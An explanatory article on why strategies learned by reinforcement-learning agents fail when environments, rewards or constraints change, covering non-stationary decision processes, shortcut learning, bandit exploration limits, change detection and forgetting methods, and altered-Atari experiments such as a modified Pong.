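# Why heuristic strategies learned by AI agents fail when environments and constraints change

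## Learned strategies and the ways an environment can change

An AI agent is a system that observes its situation, acts over many steps and is judged by its results. Examples include programs that play video games, controllers that move a robot's legs and language models that operate a computer. Most agents are trained, either by trial and error with a reward for good results or by imitating recorded behaviour. What they learn often depends on regularities in the training environment that nobody wrote into the task, such as a road that was always open or a floor that was never slippery. When such a regularity ends, the learned behaviour may work slightly less well or fail almost completely.

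### The decision process

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In current systems, it is usually a trained neural network. In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number called a reward after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, (S, A, p, r). S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that matters for the future, so an agent that sees the whole state gains nothing by remembering earlier states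 and actions.

For example, an agent sends a delivery van across a river every morning. The state includes the van's position and road conditions, and the two actions are taking the bridge and taking the ring road. A delivery earns 60 points minus one per minute of travel, and a van that doesn't arrive within an hour earns nothing. On each of 100 training days, the bridge takes 12 minutes and the ring road takes 20, so the bridge earns 48 points and the ring road earns 40.

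Nothing in (S, A, p, r) depends on time, so the process is stationary. Under the usual discounting of later rewards, some fixed policy is therefore optimal at all times. To describe an environment that changes, Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a time index to the dynamics and the reward, which become p_t and r_t. A constraint is a limit that the agent must respect while it pursues reward, such as a maximum speed or a cash balance that may not go below zero. Constraints can have a time index too, and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) allows their validity to change over time along with everything else.

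In such a non-stationary environment, the best action in the same state can differ between Monday and Tuesday. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) therefore describes the best policy as a series of sub-policies, one for each time step. Lecarpentier and Rachelson call the stationary process obtained by freezing the environment at one moment a "snapshot". A policy that is best in one snapshot may not be best in another. The agent cannot prepare for these changes by exploring, because it can only try actions under today's conditions.

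The same situation can also be described as an unchanging world in which part of the state is hidden. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is equivalent to a process with changing dynamics and rewards. Whether the bridge is open is then a hidden variable that had the same value on all 100 training days. This description probably makes the problem easier to see, since training cannot teach an agent to respond to a variable that never changes.

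### Why training produces heuristic strategies

A heuristic strategy is a policy that chooses actions by a cue, habit or rule of thumb that worked in training, such as "always take the bridge", without computing their consequences. A shortcut is a heuristic strategy that relies on a cue that only happened to accompany the right action in training. If a blue sign stood beside the bridge road on every training day, a policy that steers towards blue signs would do as well as one that steers towards the bridge, until someone moved the sign. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

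"Heuristic" is a neutral term here, since some simple rules hold up very well under change. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics in psychology as efficient processes that ignore part of the information, and treats how well they work in an uncertain world as an empirical question.

Comparing three policies for the delivery agent helps explain why training so readily ends in a heuristic. The agent now has a live traffic feed and is notified of any charges. The first policy always takes the bridge. The second reads the two travel times and takes the faster road. The third calculates what each road would earn that day, after travel time and charges, and takes the better one. The bridge then either closes, so that a van sent there waits at the barrier until the hour is up, or stays open with a toll worth 15 points.

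| Policy | Points per training day | Bridge closed | Toll of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 48 | 0 | 33 |
| Take the faster road | 48 | 40 | 33 |
| Take the road that earns more | 48 | 40 | 40 |

All three policies take the same action every morning of the 100 training days, and each earns 4,800 points. Their training records are therefore identical, and an algorithm given only these records cannot tell the policies apart. The policy that compares travel times still works after the closure but fails when the toll is introduced, because it too relies on a regularity in training, which is that only travel time mattered. Whether a policy counts as heuristic is therefore partly a matter of degree.

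*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many solutions that score equally well on data like the training data. Incidental choices, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting values, determine which one it returns, and the solutions can behave very differently in use. The paper's argument concerns systems that make predictions, but it also applies to agents, including language models. A model may be capable of several policies, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) attributes some failures to reward having selected the wrong one while the model remained capable of the right one.

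A tie is a milder problem than structural failure, in which the solution that would hold up in use scores worse in training. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the two. Suppose checking the traffic feed takes half a minute. The two policies that check it now earn 47.5 points a day and the habit still earns 48, so training for the highest score favours the policy that will fail. Training can also favour such a policy because it is easier to learn. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robot policies, describes shortcut learning as using a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule.

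*When Listening Becomes Easier* argues that more training data helps only if it contains the relevant variation. Another thousand mornings with an open, free bridge would leave the three policies tied. Unlike prediction systems, agents also determine what they experience through their own actions, so an agent that has settled on the bridge stops collecting evidence about the ring road.

### What changes, and in what manner

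A change can enter the environment in four places, and each calls for a different response.

- **What the agent observes.** The traffic feed switches from minutes to seconds, or somebody repaints the blue sign. The roads are as before, and so is the best action.
- **The dynamics.** The bridge closes, or roadworks slow it down. The same action now leads somewhere else or takes longer.
- **The rewards or trade-offs.** The city introduces a toll. Every action still has the effect it had in training, but the ranking of the results is different.
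- **The constraints.** The city bans heavy vans from the bridge. Crossing remains possible and fast, and the reward for it is still 48 points, so an agent that attends only to reward receives no sign that anything is wrong.

Researchers have studied some kinds of environmental change more than others. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) catalogued 55 test environments in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The starting situation varied in 42 of them, the observations in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19. Only one environment varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. They attribute this to the fact that it is easier to change how a simulator looks or rearrange its objects than to build one with adjustable physics.

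Changes also differ in speed. In an abrupt change, the environment is constant until some moment, then switches to a different constant value. A gradual change has a bounded rate. Khetarpal and colleagues express this by requiring the difference between the environment at times t and t′ to be less than C·|t − t′| for some constant C. This bound keeps recent experience useful. If travel times drift by at most a minute a day, yesterday's figure is wrong by at most a minute, but after a sudden closure it is useless.

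An announced change comes with a signal, such as a closure notice or a new instruction, whereas an agent must infer a hidden change from what happens. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, place several cases between the two, including unreliable signals and evidence that arrives only after a long delay. They warn against treating success with announced changes as evidence about hidden ones, since an agent can handle an announced change just by reading the notice.

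Some hidden changes can't be detected in ordinary operation. If a new bypass cuts the ring road trip to eight minutes, the agent that always takes the bridge will find that its own trips take as long as before. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with changes of this sort, which only a deliberate test can reveal, such as an occasional trip by the ring road.

A change may also be new or recurring. Rush hour comes back every day, so an agent that remembers the last one has an advantage over an agent that must work everything out from scratch. The speed of a change does not determine whether it recurs. For example, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, model change as a hidden parameter that drifts smoothly and may return to earlier values. Khetarpal and colleagues also distinguish changes that happen on their own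 from changes driven by the agent's actions, as when a large fleet that always takes the bridge clogs it.

### Frozen, learning and in-context agents

How an agent fares after a change depends on which parts of it can still vary. A frozen policy keeps the parameters (the adjustable numbers of its network) that it had at the end of training, but it can still respond to new inputs. The policy that compares travel times responds to the closure on the first morning without an update, because its rule already takes the decisive fact as an input. A frozen policy without a memory cannot learn from a failure, so if the van waits at the barrier on Monday, it will wait there again on Tuesday.

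An agent that is still learning keeps updating its parameters during use, so a failure can change its later choices. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) discusses the resulting conflict between keeping old knowledge and absorbing new knowledge, known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a taxi agent that meets different traffic in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening. If each update fits only the current traffic, what the agent learns in the evening overwrites what it learned in the morning. This loss of an earlier skill when a network is trained on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. The opposite problem is loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn new things after long training.

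In-context adaptation is a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from its record of recent events while its parameters stay fixed. Run and Ding write such a policy as π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), where θ is the fixed parameters, a_t is the action, o_t is the current observation, and C_t is the context, a record of limited length that may hold past actions, rewards, instructions or summaries. A language model can adapt in this way by reading the transcript of its own work before choosing the next step.

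Old evidence can mislead an agent after its environment changes. On the day after the closure, the delivery agent's record may contain 100 quick crossings and one failure, and a policy that follows the majority will send the van back to the barrier. Run and Ding therefore call a piece of context valid only if using it improves decisions in the current environment. Old records can still meet this test, since one from last winter may become useful again when winter returns.

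### A single shift and continuing change

Much of the evidence on learned strategies comes from experiments in which researchers train a policy in one set of environments, stop the training, and test the policy in another set. This is simpler than continuing change because the distribution shift, the difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, occurs only once, between the two phases. In the formal version that Kirk and colleagues use, a hidden or visible parameter, such as a level number or a friction coefficient, determines each environment and stays fixed throughout an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

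Such tests are justified because, as Kirk and colleagues argue, even an agent that will keep learning must perform tolerably when it is first deployed, or it would be unsafe to use. A fixed policy also needs only one audit, while each later update may require another.

But the two arrangements measure different abilities. An agent may do well in an unfamiliar environment that stays the same but fail when the environment changes halfway through an episode, and Run and Ding note that the reverse can also happen. An agent that begins each test with an empty record never has to deal with stale evidence. A large drop in a single-shift test is therefore weak evidence that the agent would fail to recover if it could keep learning, and a small drop does little to show how it would handle a change in the middle of a task.

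### How severe a failure is

The simplest measure is the relative drop, the share of its earlier score that the agent loses. The policy that always takes the bridge loses all 48 of its points, or 100 per cent, when the bridge closes, and 15 of 48, or 31 per cent, when a toll is added. Part of a drop may be unavoidable. Even the policy that picks whichever road earns more falls from 48 to 40, a loss of 17 per cent, because the environment now offers less reward. Regret excludes this part because it measures the reward lost compared with the best policy for the environment as it was at each moment.

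A small drop in performance can also mislead. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will probably show no gap between training and testing, because it performs poorly in both. The drop can also miss broken constraints. Under the ban on heavy vans, the agent that keeps crossing loses no reward but breaks the rule every day, so breaches need to be counted separately.

Run and Ding define the second measure, time to recover, as the number of steps after the change until the agent's average score over a short window reaches a chosen fraction of what the best policy would earn over the same window. The choice of fraction can greatly affect the result. Under the toll, the best policy earns 40 points and the bridge habit earns 33, which is 82.5 per cent. The habit therefore counts as recovered from the first day if the threshold is 80 per cent, but never does if the threshold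 is 90 per cent.

Neither measure shows whether the damage can be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees on regret assume it can, and essentially rely on trying every behaviour. They propose a different objective for cases where a mistake may be irreparable. The payoff of each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. For example, a 99 per cent chance of getting through each day gives only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 days. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm with this objective must either keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe, although they also identify conditions under which the need for help declines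 over time.

Some theoretical work avoids the problem of irreversible errors by scoring an agent only on how well it does from now on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) considers this approach ill suited to high-stakes settings. For example, a firm that had lost its only van on a weakened bridge would be scored as performing optimally afterward, because no policy could earn anything without a van.

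## A two-option choice in which the better option changes

A delivery agent that never drives the ring road will not find out about a new bypass there. The same failure occurs in a much smaller problem, the two-armed bandit, where simple arithmetic gives the time an agent takes to discover a change. In this problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks one of two options and receives a random reward from it, but learns nothing about what the other option would have given. A language model choosing between two unreliable tools faces this kind of choice. Learning about as efficiently as possible in a stable world makes an agent slow to find out that the world has changed.

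### How a good learner stops looking

Write μ_{i,t} for the average reward of option i at step t, μ*_t for the higher of the two averages and A_t for the option the agent picks. Its regret over T steps is the expected value of

R_T = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (μ*_t − μ_{A_t,t}).

In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) call a player who always picks the currently better option a dynamic oracle. They warn that an agent can look good against a weaker benchmark, the best single option in hindsight, while falling far behind the dynamic oracle.

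Suppose option A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and option B pays 1 with probability 0.5. Each trial of B costs 0.1 in expected reward, but the agent needs some of these trials, because A may have looked better only by luck. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does well on every stable problem of this kind must, in the long run, try the worse option about ln T / D times or more. Here D measures how easily trials of B can show that it is not as good as A:

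D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

For T = 5,000 this gives 8.52 / 0.0204, or about 417 trials of B, and a regret of about 42. These figures are rough because the bound is exact only as T grows without limit. The trials become rarer over time because the logarithm flattens out. At step t the agent tries B about once every D·t steps, which is about once every 100 steps by step 5,000 and once every 20,000 by step one million. Neural policies can stop exploring altogether.

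B's probability of giving a reward now jumps to 0.9 at step 5,000. An agent that averages all its trials of B already has 417 trials averaging 0.5. It needs about 139 new trials at 0.9 before the overall average passes A's 0.6, since (417 × 0.5 + 139 × 0.9) / 556 = 0.6. At one trial of B every 100 steps, that takes about 13,900 steps. Each step spent on A now earns 0.3 less than B would, so the agent loses roughly 4,000 points of reward during the delay, around a hundred times what it lost in its first 5,000 steps. If trials of B kept becoming rarer on the old schedule, the delay would be closer to 80,000 steps.

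The agent collects too few new samples and gives too much weight to old ones, and both problems contribute to this delay. Without the old trials, about ten new ones would be enough, because nine successes in ten are about 40 times as likely with a success rate of 0.9 as with one of 0.5. The table shows how each problem affects the delay.

| | B tried once in 100 steps | B tried once in 10 steps |
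|---|---|---|
| All 417 old trials count (139 new ones needed) | about 13,900 steps | about 1,390 steps |
| Old trials dropped (10 new ones needed) | about 1,000 steps | about 100 steps |

Old evidence can delay switching to the better option for a long time, even when new samples are plentiful. Suppose that B stays at 0.5 and A, which the agent picks at almost every step, drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The agent has about 4,583 old trials of A, so A's overall average falls below 0.5 only after roughly 2,300 more trials.

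These calculations leave out the exploration bonus that many algorithms use. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm ranks each option by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the option is tried more often. A success at B raises B's rank, so the algorithm tries B again sooner and would usually switch to it earlier than the table shows.

The bonus doesn't always lead the agent to the better option, though. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) constructs a case in which every option pays nothing for a long time. A UCB algorithm tries them all equally often, and their bonuses become small. Then one option starts to pay 1 and the others a small amount. If the algorithm happens to try one of the others first, that option's average rises just enough to keep it ranked first until the end. With two options and a long enough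 run, the expected regret is more than 15 per cent of the number of steps.

Mendelson and Tadmor call the slowness that old observations cause "belief inertia". More exploration fixes infrequent sampling but doesn't necessarily fix belief inertia. An ε-greedy agent, for example, picks an option at random on a fraction ε of its steps and otherwise picks the one with the higher average. If one option always pays 0.5 and the other pays 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second, the second option's average stays below 0.5 until the agent has tried it as often since the change as before. The two halves are equally long and the agent explores at random at the same rate in both, so the chance of not catching up in time is at least one half. A higher ε adds 0s to the average in the first half as fast as it adds 1s in the second. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that the worst-case regret is at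 least T/8 for every value of ε.

These cases show that a single change in which option is better can be enough to make the algorithm perform poorly. They are worst cases designed around the algorithm, so they give little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### What low regret in a stable world costs

A smarter rule for exploring cannot remove the problem entirely. Garivier and Moulines, who studied bandits whose rewards switch at unknown times, argued that this limit applies to any algorithm.

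If an agent tries the worse option N times, on average, over T stable steps, then the run can be divided into stretches of T/(2N) steps that contain an average of half a trial each. In at least one of these stretches, the agent has at least an even chance of not trying the option at all. If that option becomes the better one during this stretch only, the agent observes nothing different from the stable world until it tries the option, so it behaves the same way. It therefore has at least an even chance of missing the whole opportunity, and its expected loss is proportional to T/N.

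Regret in the stable world is proportional to N, so the product of the two losses is at least proportional to T. An algorithm with logarithmic regret in a stable world therefore has regret of order T / ln T in some changing world, which is barely better than never adapting. The best compromise makes both losses of order √T. To achieve it, the agent must keep trying B much more often than a stable world would justify, and these extra trials add to its regret whether or not anything ever changes.

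### Windows, discounts and variation budgets

The standard remedy is to make the algorithm gradually or completely forget old observations. A sliding-window algorithm calculates its averages and bonuses from only the last τ steps, while a discounting algorithm multiplies the weight of each observation by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. Forgetting also restores exploration, because an option with few recent trials gets a large bonus again. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that both versions of UCB clearly beat the unmodified algorithm on the changing problems tested, with the sliding window slightly ahead.

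Applying the Lai–Robbins formula within each window gives an estimate of how much reward the agent loses by using one. With τ = 2,000, the agent in the example would need about 372 trials of B in every window, or one in every five or six steps. Over 100,000 stable steps it would lose about 1,860 in reward, against about 56 for an agent that forgets nothing. With τ = 500, it would need about 304 trials of the worse option out of 500, so the window is too short to tell 0.6 from 0.5 reliably.

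No choice of τ removes this conflict. Mendelson and Tadmor show that a short window causes a loss of order T/√τ, ignoring logarithms, when the environment is stable and the options differ only slightly. A long window can lock the agent onto a poor option after one change, causing a loss of order τ. The two losses are equal when τ is about T^(2/3), so standard sliding-window UCB has a worst-case regret of at least that order. Other algorithms achieve roughly √T on the same problems, which have at most one change, so the weakness lies in the sliding window.

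Simple rules from the study of animal behaviour have a related weakness. Groß, Houston and colleagues examine two widely used learning rules in *Simple learning rules to cope with changing environments*, where the reward probabilities change at random. For a range of learning rates, both rules in effect pick the action with the shortest current run of failures. They work well over short periods, but over long periods they mostly do no better than an agent could with no knowledge of the environment. This is probably because an abandoned action keeps its run of failures until the agent tries it again, so the agent returns to it only after a longer run of failures elsewhere, however much the abandoned action has improved. A simple extension of the rules overcomes the problem.

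How well any algorithm can do depends on how much the world changes. Counting the changes is a crude measure, since a drift of 0.001 per step would count as a change at every step. Besbes and colleagues use a variation budget V_T instead, which is an upper limit on the total movement of the average rewards:

Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} max_i |μ_{i,t} − μ_{i,t+1}| ≤ V_T.

B's jump from 0.5 to 0.9 uses 0.4 of the budget V_T, as would 40 steps of 0.01 in the same direction. For K options, the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve is provably of order (K·V_T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to a term logarithmic in K.

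A rough argument with two options shows where the exponents come from. The hardest case for the agent has many changes, each too small to identify before the next one. Suppose the run is divided into batches, and in each batch one option, drawn at random, has an average reward ε higher than the other. Recognising a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² trials. If the batches are about that long, the agent can't reliably identify the better option before the next draw, so its total loss is on the order of ε·T. There are about ε²·T batches and each switch uses about ε of the budget V_T, so ε³·T ≤ V_T. The largest possible ε is therefore (V_T/T)^(1/3), which gives a loss on the order of V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For a million steps and a budget of 1, the difference is 0.01 and the better option may change every 10,000 steps.

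If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and no algorithm approaches the performance of the dynamic oracle. Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between remembering and forgetting. Using more past observations makes an estimate less noisy, but the estimate may then be out of date.

### From two options to full decision processes

The best window length depends on how much the environment will change, which the agent usually doesn't know. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a method that doesn't require this knowledge and extends from bandits to decision processes with states. MASTER can wrap any learning algorithm that both performs well when the environment is nearly stable and supplies an optimistic estimate of the reward it can achieve.

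MASTER runs several copies of that algorithm, some for a few steps and others for long blocks. At each step, the shortest scheduled copy chooses the action while the others pause. Short copies start without old data, so they can detect that an abandoned option has improved. MASTER restarts everything if a copy's average reward is well above the optimistic estimates made since the block began, which suggests that something has improved. It also restarts if rewards are well below the estimates, which suggests that something has got worse. In most of the settings considered, its regret grows at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

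Those logarithmic factors, along with large constants, raise the thresholds for MASTER's two tests, while the differences that the tests measure have an upper limit because rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that the two tests therefore cannot both fire in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps, which is 39 years at one decision per second. For a two-option bandit, the minimum is 143 billion steps. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its guarantee is also uninformative for runs of up to 4 × 10^14 steps, because the limit it places on regret exceeds the largest regret possible. In the paper's simulations, methods with a dedicated change detector consistently did better. These results don't refute the growth rate, and lower thresholds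 might work in practice, but the existing proof wouldn't cover them.

After detecting a change, an agent in a decision process must still work out which actions are now best. When a bridge closes, the best first turn may change for every starting point in the city, even those far from the river. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) examines how much computation such an update takes when the agent knows exactly what has changed. It considers the smallest kind of change, in which some probability moves from one next state to another for one action in one state. It proves that keeping even an approximate estimate of the best achievable reward up to date can take, per change, nearly as much time as the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps in an episode. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis,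 a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems that is stronger than P ≠ NP.

This is again a worst case, which Papadimitriou and Peng present as a warning sign rather than a final conclusion. It does suggest that starting again may take no more computation than repairing an old solution. Adding a new action, such as crossing a new bridge, is much easier to handle than altering an existing one, as when a bridge closes, and the computation it takes doesn't depend on the number of states.

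Old data can also make an agent's learned model of the dynamics underestimate its own errors. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. This estimate shrinks as data accumulates, even if the data is out of date, so after a change it can be low for predictions that are wrong. An agent that explores where its model is uncertain will then explore in the wrong places. In a test with a simulated pendulum whose motor suddenly weakened, an agent trained on all past data failed to adapt, while agents that periodically emptied their data store or kept only recent episodes recovered.

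### Changes that ordinary operation cannot reveal

An agent that never tries B receives the same rewards whether B's reward is 0.5 or 0.9. The same thing can happen in a machine with many parts, even if no one chose to stop exploring. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* defines a change as dormant under a policy if every possible trajectory (sequence of states and actions) has the same probability with or without the change. For example, a robot may have lost most of the strength in a joint that its current task doesn't use. Data from that task contains no information about the fault, so neither a better detector nor a longer wait can reveal it.

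The paper's method tests one motor at a time with a short movement and compares the response with predictions for a healthy and a weakened motor. It runs a small number of these tests before the next task is known, then either corrects the robot's policies for the fault or falls back on a safe alternative. On a simulated two-legged runner, it detected 75 per cent of the faults, against 33.5 per cent for the best competing method. On a simulated humanoid, it detected only 16.5 per cent, less than the 24 per cent detected by a competing method.

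Finding more faults didn't always lead to better performance. On a four-legged robot, the method found 55.5 per cent of the faults and a competing method found 6 per cent, yet the competing method scored slightly higher on the later tasks (0.977 against 0.973). The benefit was largest for severe faults. With motors at 20 per cent of their normal effectiveness, the method averaged 0.85 across four robots, and no competing method scored above 0.69. The advantage disappeared for mild faults, because the response to a test movement hardly differed from noise. The method also relies on a prepared set of tests and assumes that at most one component has changed, which makes the problem easier than searching for any possible change.

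### Detecting a change and forgetting what is old

Some systems don't need deliberate tests, because their normal operation exposes the change. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) deals with controllers that hold a system's output near a target while estimating how the system responds. Under ideal control, the output varies around the target only because of unpredictable noise, so any additional variation is a sign that the system has changed. The controller can monitor this variation without experimenting and explore only after an alarm. The √T argument does not apply because it depends on a change that normal operation doesn't reveal, but the result covers only changes that show up in the output.

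Bandit algorithms with change detectors need extra trials to gather evidence of a change. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) studies options whose condition keeps changing even when the agent doesn't choose them. Simply adding a detector to an existing algorithm can then cause unreliable alarms and too many restarts, because these ordinary changes hide the real shifts. The proposed framework adds exploration that diminishes over time, and it doesn't require advance knowledge of how often shifts occur.

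Making a detector respond faster to changes also makes it raise more false alarms. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained pairs of agents in which one describes a goal and the other moves to it. They changed the reward after 20,000 episodes and compared three detectors that monitor only the rewards. The figures are averages over three runs, except where only one run produced a detection.

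| Signal tested for change | Episodes until detection | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed reward | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of the smoothed reward | 251 | 11 |
| Raw reward | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 |

The fastest detector raised an alarm within 104 episodes of the change, but it gave a false alarm about once every 67 episodes, so it would probably have raised one in that time anyway. The detector based on variability gave a false alarm only about once every 1,900 episodes, so its alarm 251 episodes after the change is much better evidence that it had detected the change. All three detectors use only the reward stream, so none could find a dormant fault.

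Forgetting can also work without a detector. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, work with agents that estimate the value of each action in each state. During training, their method repeatedly picks states at random and moves the estimates there slightly towards a fixed baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, a) + η·b,

where Q is the estimated value and η the rate of forgetting. Experience keeps correcting the estimates for states that the agent visits often, while those for neglected states drift to b. If b is high, neglected actions gradually become attractive and the agent tries them again. In the two-option example, B's estimate of 0.5 would rise until it passed 0.6, even without a new trial.

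They tested this on a simulated car that must swing back and forth to climb a hill while its engine slowly loses power. A standard agent came to overestimate the value of states near the top. With forgetting, the agent took more swings as the engine weakened and still reached the top in nearly all the sampled runs. In all six changing environments, the method improved on the algorithms it extends. It also had the best average rank, but its lead wasn't statistically significant. PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, ranked close behind.

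The method must generate realistic states at random, which is hard when the agent sees camera images. Choosing the forgetting rate η is also difficult. Störck and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error of a neglected estimate and show that this limit is lowest with either complete forgetting or none, depending on whether the baseline or the old estimate is likely to be further from the truth. An agent that has stopped checking usually can't tell which is further, so in practice Störck and colleagues choose a rate in between.

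## Atari players tested on altered games

In a bandit problem, an agent fails because it stops collecting information about one of its options. An agent can also fail when it observes everything it needs, if its policy relies on the wrong part of those observations. Much of the evidence for this comes from Atari 2600 video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning. Researchers train an agent on the original game, freeze its policy, change one feature of the game and compare the scores.

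### The paddle and the ball

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the two are usually at about the same height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that agents can learn to position their own paddle by looking at the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This shortcut does not lower the agent's score in training, because the opponent's paddle and the ball are nearly always at similar heights.

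Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, separated the ball's movement from the opponent's. In their version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The ball is still visible and moves as before, so an agent that tracked it should play equally well. DQN, an algorithm from 2015 that estimates how much reward each action will bring, fell from 19 points to −15, and PPO fell from 18 to −15. Random play scores about −21.

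Attention maps had not revealed the shortcut. These maps mark the parts of the picture that most affect an agent's choice, and for PPO in Pong they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player. They don't show how the policy uses each part, so Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game can show which cue an agent depends on.

They also argue that the change should make the game simpler. An agent that fails at a harder version may be failing because of the extra difficulty, so failure at a version that people find no harder is better evidence that the agent had learned the wrong thing.

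### How the experiment worked

The source code of the original games isn't public, so researchers cannot rewrite the rules directly. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced software that overwrites selected values in a game's memory while it runs. For example, it freezes the Pong opponent by resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous position whenever the stored value for the ball's horizontal speed shows that the ball is heading for the agent. By 2025, its collection of altered games had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games.

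Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from the screen image, along with several agents that receive information about the objects on the screen. Most had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The main comparison covers 17 games and about 30 variations (30 in the paper's text, 32 in its appendix). None of the agents trained on the altered games.

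A second comparison tested volunteers recruited online on 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each volunteer practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with the score recorded, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. There appear to have been 128 participants, or eight or nine per game. The main text gives both 128 and 134, but according to the appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions for inactivity, technical trouble or missing phases.

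Because an alteration can make points easier or harder to get by luck, the study subtracts the score of random play before it calculates a change in performance:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

M is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered game. In Pong, PPO's margin over random play falls from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of about 85 per cent.

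### What happened to the scores

The table gives average scores before and after the change for seven of the 15 games.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 → −21 |
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 2 → 1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 | 1 → 1 |
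| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 | 0 → 1 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 244 → 202 |
| Bowling: only two pins | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 | 110 → 192 | 63 → 90 |

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the alteration added police cars that chase the player, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man.

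IMPALA, an algorithm with a more elaborate network than most of the others, held up best among the agents that learn from the screen. It still lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games. Bowling is one of the 10 only because the score of random play is subtracted from the agent's score. IMPALA's raw score in Bowling rose from 45 to 62, but the score of random play rose even more. The loss is clear in the other nine games, and IMPALA scored zero in four of them.

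Even so, IMPALA's average over the larger set of variations stayed above the human reference, which comes from the scores of professional game testers. This was possible because IMPALA had started far ahead. In Breakout, it lost three quarters of its score and still had 76 points, while the testers scored 31 on the original game. The average also leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few zeros have little effect on it.

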